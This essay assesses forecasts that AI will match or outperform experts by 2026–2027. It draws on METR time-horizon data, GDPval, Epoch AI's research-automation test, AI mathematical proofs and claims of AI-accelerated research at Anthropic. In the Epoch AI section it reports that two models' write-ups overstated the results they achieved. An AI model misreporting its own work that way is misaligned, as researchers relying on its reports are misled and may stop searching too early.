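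Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who had early access to Fable 5.2, judges it favorably but says only that it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) explains that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out dealing with other people, which the strict reading includes. OpenAI goes further in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertising professional work that matches industry standards, but GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the models that failed Epoch AI's trial.

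A new model could pass 50% on the Remote Labor Index before the end of the year. Fable 5.2 is less than nine points short of that, and it scored 20 points more than Opus 5.5. Passing 50% would be a notable result for freelance design and media work, but it would not show whether a model meets the strict reading. That would require testing how models handle unclear instructions, revisions and contact with other people in most industries. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it planned to add more interactive and ambiguous tasks to GDPval, but gave no date. Even if a model released in the next 25 days were good enough, there would hardly be time to test it and publish the results.

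## Is the forecast for the end of 2027 on course?

Schrittwieser's third forecast, that models will "frequently outperform experts on many tasks" by the end of 2027, is easier to meet than it sounds. "Frequently" need not mean more than half the time, and "many tasks" could leave out most of what any one profession does. On this loose reading, GPT-5.2 Pro met the forecast in December 2025, when it won 60% of its GDPval comparisons outright. To average 60%, it must have won more than half of its comparisons in at least nine of the 44 occupations, because perfect scores in eight and 50% in the rest would average only 59%. The forecast is still open on a strict reading, which requires models to usually beat experts in real jobs, including at judgment tasks.

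### Results in mathematics

In mathematics, models have gone beyond what experts had achieved. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Nobody doubts the proof, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

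On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do it with substantially fewer. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) says that decades of work had brought the known exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

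These results don't settle the forecast for other work, because a computer can check a proof. Suppose an agent has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem. If 10,000 agents try independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and a checker can discard the failures. Without a checker, someone would have to find the ten or so good answers among 10,000, and the agents would be nearly useless. Automatic checks also help in training. Developers have made large gains in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, but it is harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good.

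Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, found a similar contrast in August when she reviewed her 2026 predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. But no agent was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests, which involves finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and keeping a seating chart. Cotra wasn't even sure one could manage a child's birthday party. Some parts of mathematical work are also hard to check, and several people told her that agents still couldn't explain their research well enough to write a paper for a top journal.

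### METR's November update

METR's November 20 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers both checkable work and judgment tasks. METR estimates that some tasks in the new suite would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

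If that pace continued from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the best models would reach tasks of about 18 work weeks by the end of 2027. Doubling every seven months would give a horizon of four to five weeks. A longer horizon would let models attempt more of what experts do, but the third prediction requires them to outperform experts. Even an 18-week horizon would not show that, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

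Models did worse than people on judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

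METR's ratings do suggest progress, though. It rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run. The ratings are coarse grades from one organization's staff, and they don't provide a growth rate to extrapolate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

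### Epoch AI's training-method test

Epoch AI tested something closer to a researcher's job by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on October 7, 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

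The test is demanding, since most researchers would also fail to match a good new method on request. The outcome is still informative because the models had automatic feedback on how well each idea worked, as in mathematics. But each experiment cost money, so they had to choose which ideas to try. The overstated write-ups are a separate problem for anyone who wants to rely on a model's judgment, because a researcher who mistakes a weak method for a strong one will stop looking too early.

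### Did straight lines beat the experts?

Schrittwieser also argued in his essay that extending straight lines on graphs predicts the future better than most experts do. People's forecasts for 2026 offer a partial test of this claim.

In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her estimate in case the recent speed-up was real. By March she considered even the raised estimate much too conservative. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached her 80th percentile more than three months early.

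The best superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records, reportedly expected the longest 80% horizon to be three to four hours by the end of 2026. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* says they made the forecast in early May and that Claude Mythos reached that range later that month. The article is an AI-written summary of a post by Ethan Mollick, and its dates are doubtful, since METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8. If the rest is right, a model with the horizon the superforecasters expected by December already existed when they made their forecast.

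The table compares these forecasts with two straight lines, both calculated from GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 13 hours in September 2026, 19 hours at year-end | About 40 hours in September |
| Doubling every four months | 34 hours in September 2026, 66 hours at year-end | About 40 hours in September |
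| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at year-end | About 40 hours in September |
| Superforecasters, May 2026 | 3 to 4 hours at 80% success, at year-end | Reportedly reached in May |

Cotra's forecast was closer than the seven-month line Schrittwieser showed, but the four-month line was much closer than either. Extending a straight line therefore beat the experts only if the forecaster chose the right stretch of data, which in September 2025 meant trusting a short recent stretch over six years of results. The comparison is rough because METR tested GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on different tasks.

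The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it faster than their total spending. METR's latest doubling time shows no slowdown so far, but the argument still applies to 2027.

Extrapolation can also be far off. One group of researchers measures the time horizons of models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that these horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would be 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour.

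Nearly all these forecasts were too low, which supports Schrittwieser's complaint that people underestimate AI progress. But Cotra started from the same graph as he did, and the 30-minute forecast was also based on past data. Schrittwieser was criticizing a different group, commentators who saw a plateau and rarely gave numbers that anyone could check. Some forecasts for work outside benchmarks have also been too high. By Naam's comparison, the scenario *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon 111 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research.

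### Objections to extending the trend

Equal steps on METR's graph may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time t. The two statisticians let the line bend. In the simpler of their two versions, a model's chance of success p is given by

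log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. The best-fitting curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their versions predicted results on tasks held out from fitting better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they tried. However, most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also say they do not challenge the exponential growth, since their method never uses release dates. Their finding matters more for 2027, when horizons may extend to tasks of several weeks, because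 difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate. If it rose faster, horizons would grow more slowly even if models improved as fast as before. If it barely rose, horizons would grow very quickly.

METR accepts part of this criticism. In METR's January note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa wrote that a flexible curve would be better than the present one (METR, 2026). The 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought. Because one curve with two parameters has to fit all the results, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This makes the superforecasters' target unreliable. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, but OpenAI's internal data give a reason to doubt that for real work, since the implied 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October.

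Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that "exponential" progress in AI has no clear meaning because nobody has a scale on which each extra unit represents the same amount of capability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets four, but is not "50% better". Lewis applies this to time horizons, using the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was more than six hours longer than Opus 4.5's. If capability grew in proportion to the horizon, that one step would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the step is just over one doubling, after about 13 earlier doublings since GPT-2.

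Lewis suggests that METR's horizon is roughly ten raised to a multiple of a model's total score on the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's results fit this well, because the ability scores from their fuller model, which don't involve hours, reproduce METR's graph almost exactly after rescaling. A straight line on METR's graph could therefore represent steady improvement in ability that looks explosive only when converted into hours.

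In answer to a related question, METR reported that an exponential curve fit the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. That is a good reason to describe horizons as growing exponentially, but it doesn't answer Lewis, who questions whether horizons measure capability. His objection weakens Schrittwieser's title more than his predictions. Eight hours is a definite length of time, and "outperform" requires only a ranking, which Lewis accepts that tests can provide. The objection does rule out arguing that a model with a horizon ten times as long is ten times as capable, and so must soon beat experts at everything.

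METR's data can't settle whether the growth will continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data and found that they matched closely for the past but gave very different forecasts. METR rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. There could still be a ceiling, even though the data can't locate it.

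Measurement error is a smaller worry. Errors in the human times hardly change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found they could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that is only a little over four months of growth at the current pace. The doubling time could be biased, though, if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. Changes in method can also affect the growth rate. Correcting the regularization mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but earlier ones by less, according to METR (2026). METR's David Rein stressed how noisy Opus 4.6's result was, according to Understanding AI.

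### Could AI research speed itself up?

Progress may also accelerate if AI does more of the work of improving AI. METR spent several months examining this at Anthropic, Schrittwieser's employer. It found that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months, measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR thought AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

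In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what this implies for the researchers. Capabilities depend on computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to increase four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current figure at around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12. Cotra did not work on METR's report and stresses that her estimate is very uncertain.

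Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Google found no significant acceleration in its own research. A tenfold gain in labor is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's test, unless Anthropic's internal models are much better than Claude Fable 5 or the gain comes mostly from carrying out ideas that people choose. That second kind of gain would help models improve quickly, but it wouldn't show that they have good judgment themselves.

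### What would settle it by December 2027

The loose reading needs no further evidence. Testing the strict one requires choosing the tasks in advance, because anyone who chooses them afterwards could find many where models win and many where they lose.

METR's evaluation-design task would be a good test if its researchers compared models' designs with their colleagues' without knowing which were which. Models would pass if the researchers preferred theirs more than half the time. Epoch AI could repeat its experiment with a training method that no model had seen, and a model would pass if it exceeded the human gain. But both tests concern AI research, and the forecast is about experts in general. Testing it would also require comparisons in law, health care, engineering and other fields, in which models had to handle unclear requests and revise their work after criticism. Models would need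 to win most of these comparisons outright, since ties wouldn't count as outperforming experts.

On the strict reading, the prediction would fail if models could do months of programming by the end of 2027 but METR's staff still had no use for the evaluations they design, or if Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI still couldn't hand over ordinary office tasks. We think failure is more likely than success. Models have less than 13 months to go from borderline at best to beating experts at judgment tasks, and developers have no automatic way to check this work in training. The best argument for success is the speed of recent gains. Opus 5.5's improvement at designing evaluations took about a year, and the best score on real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.
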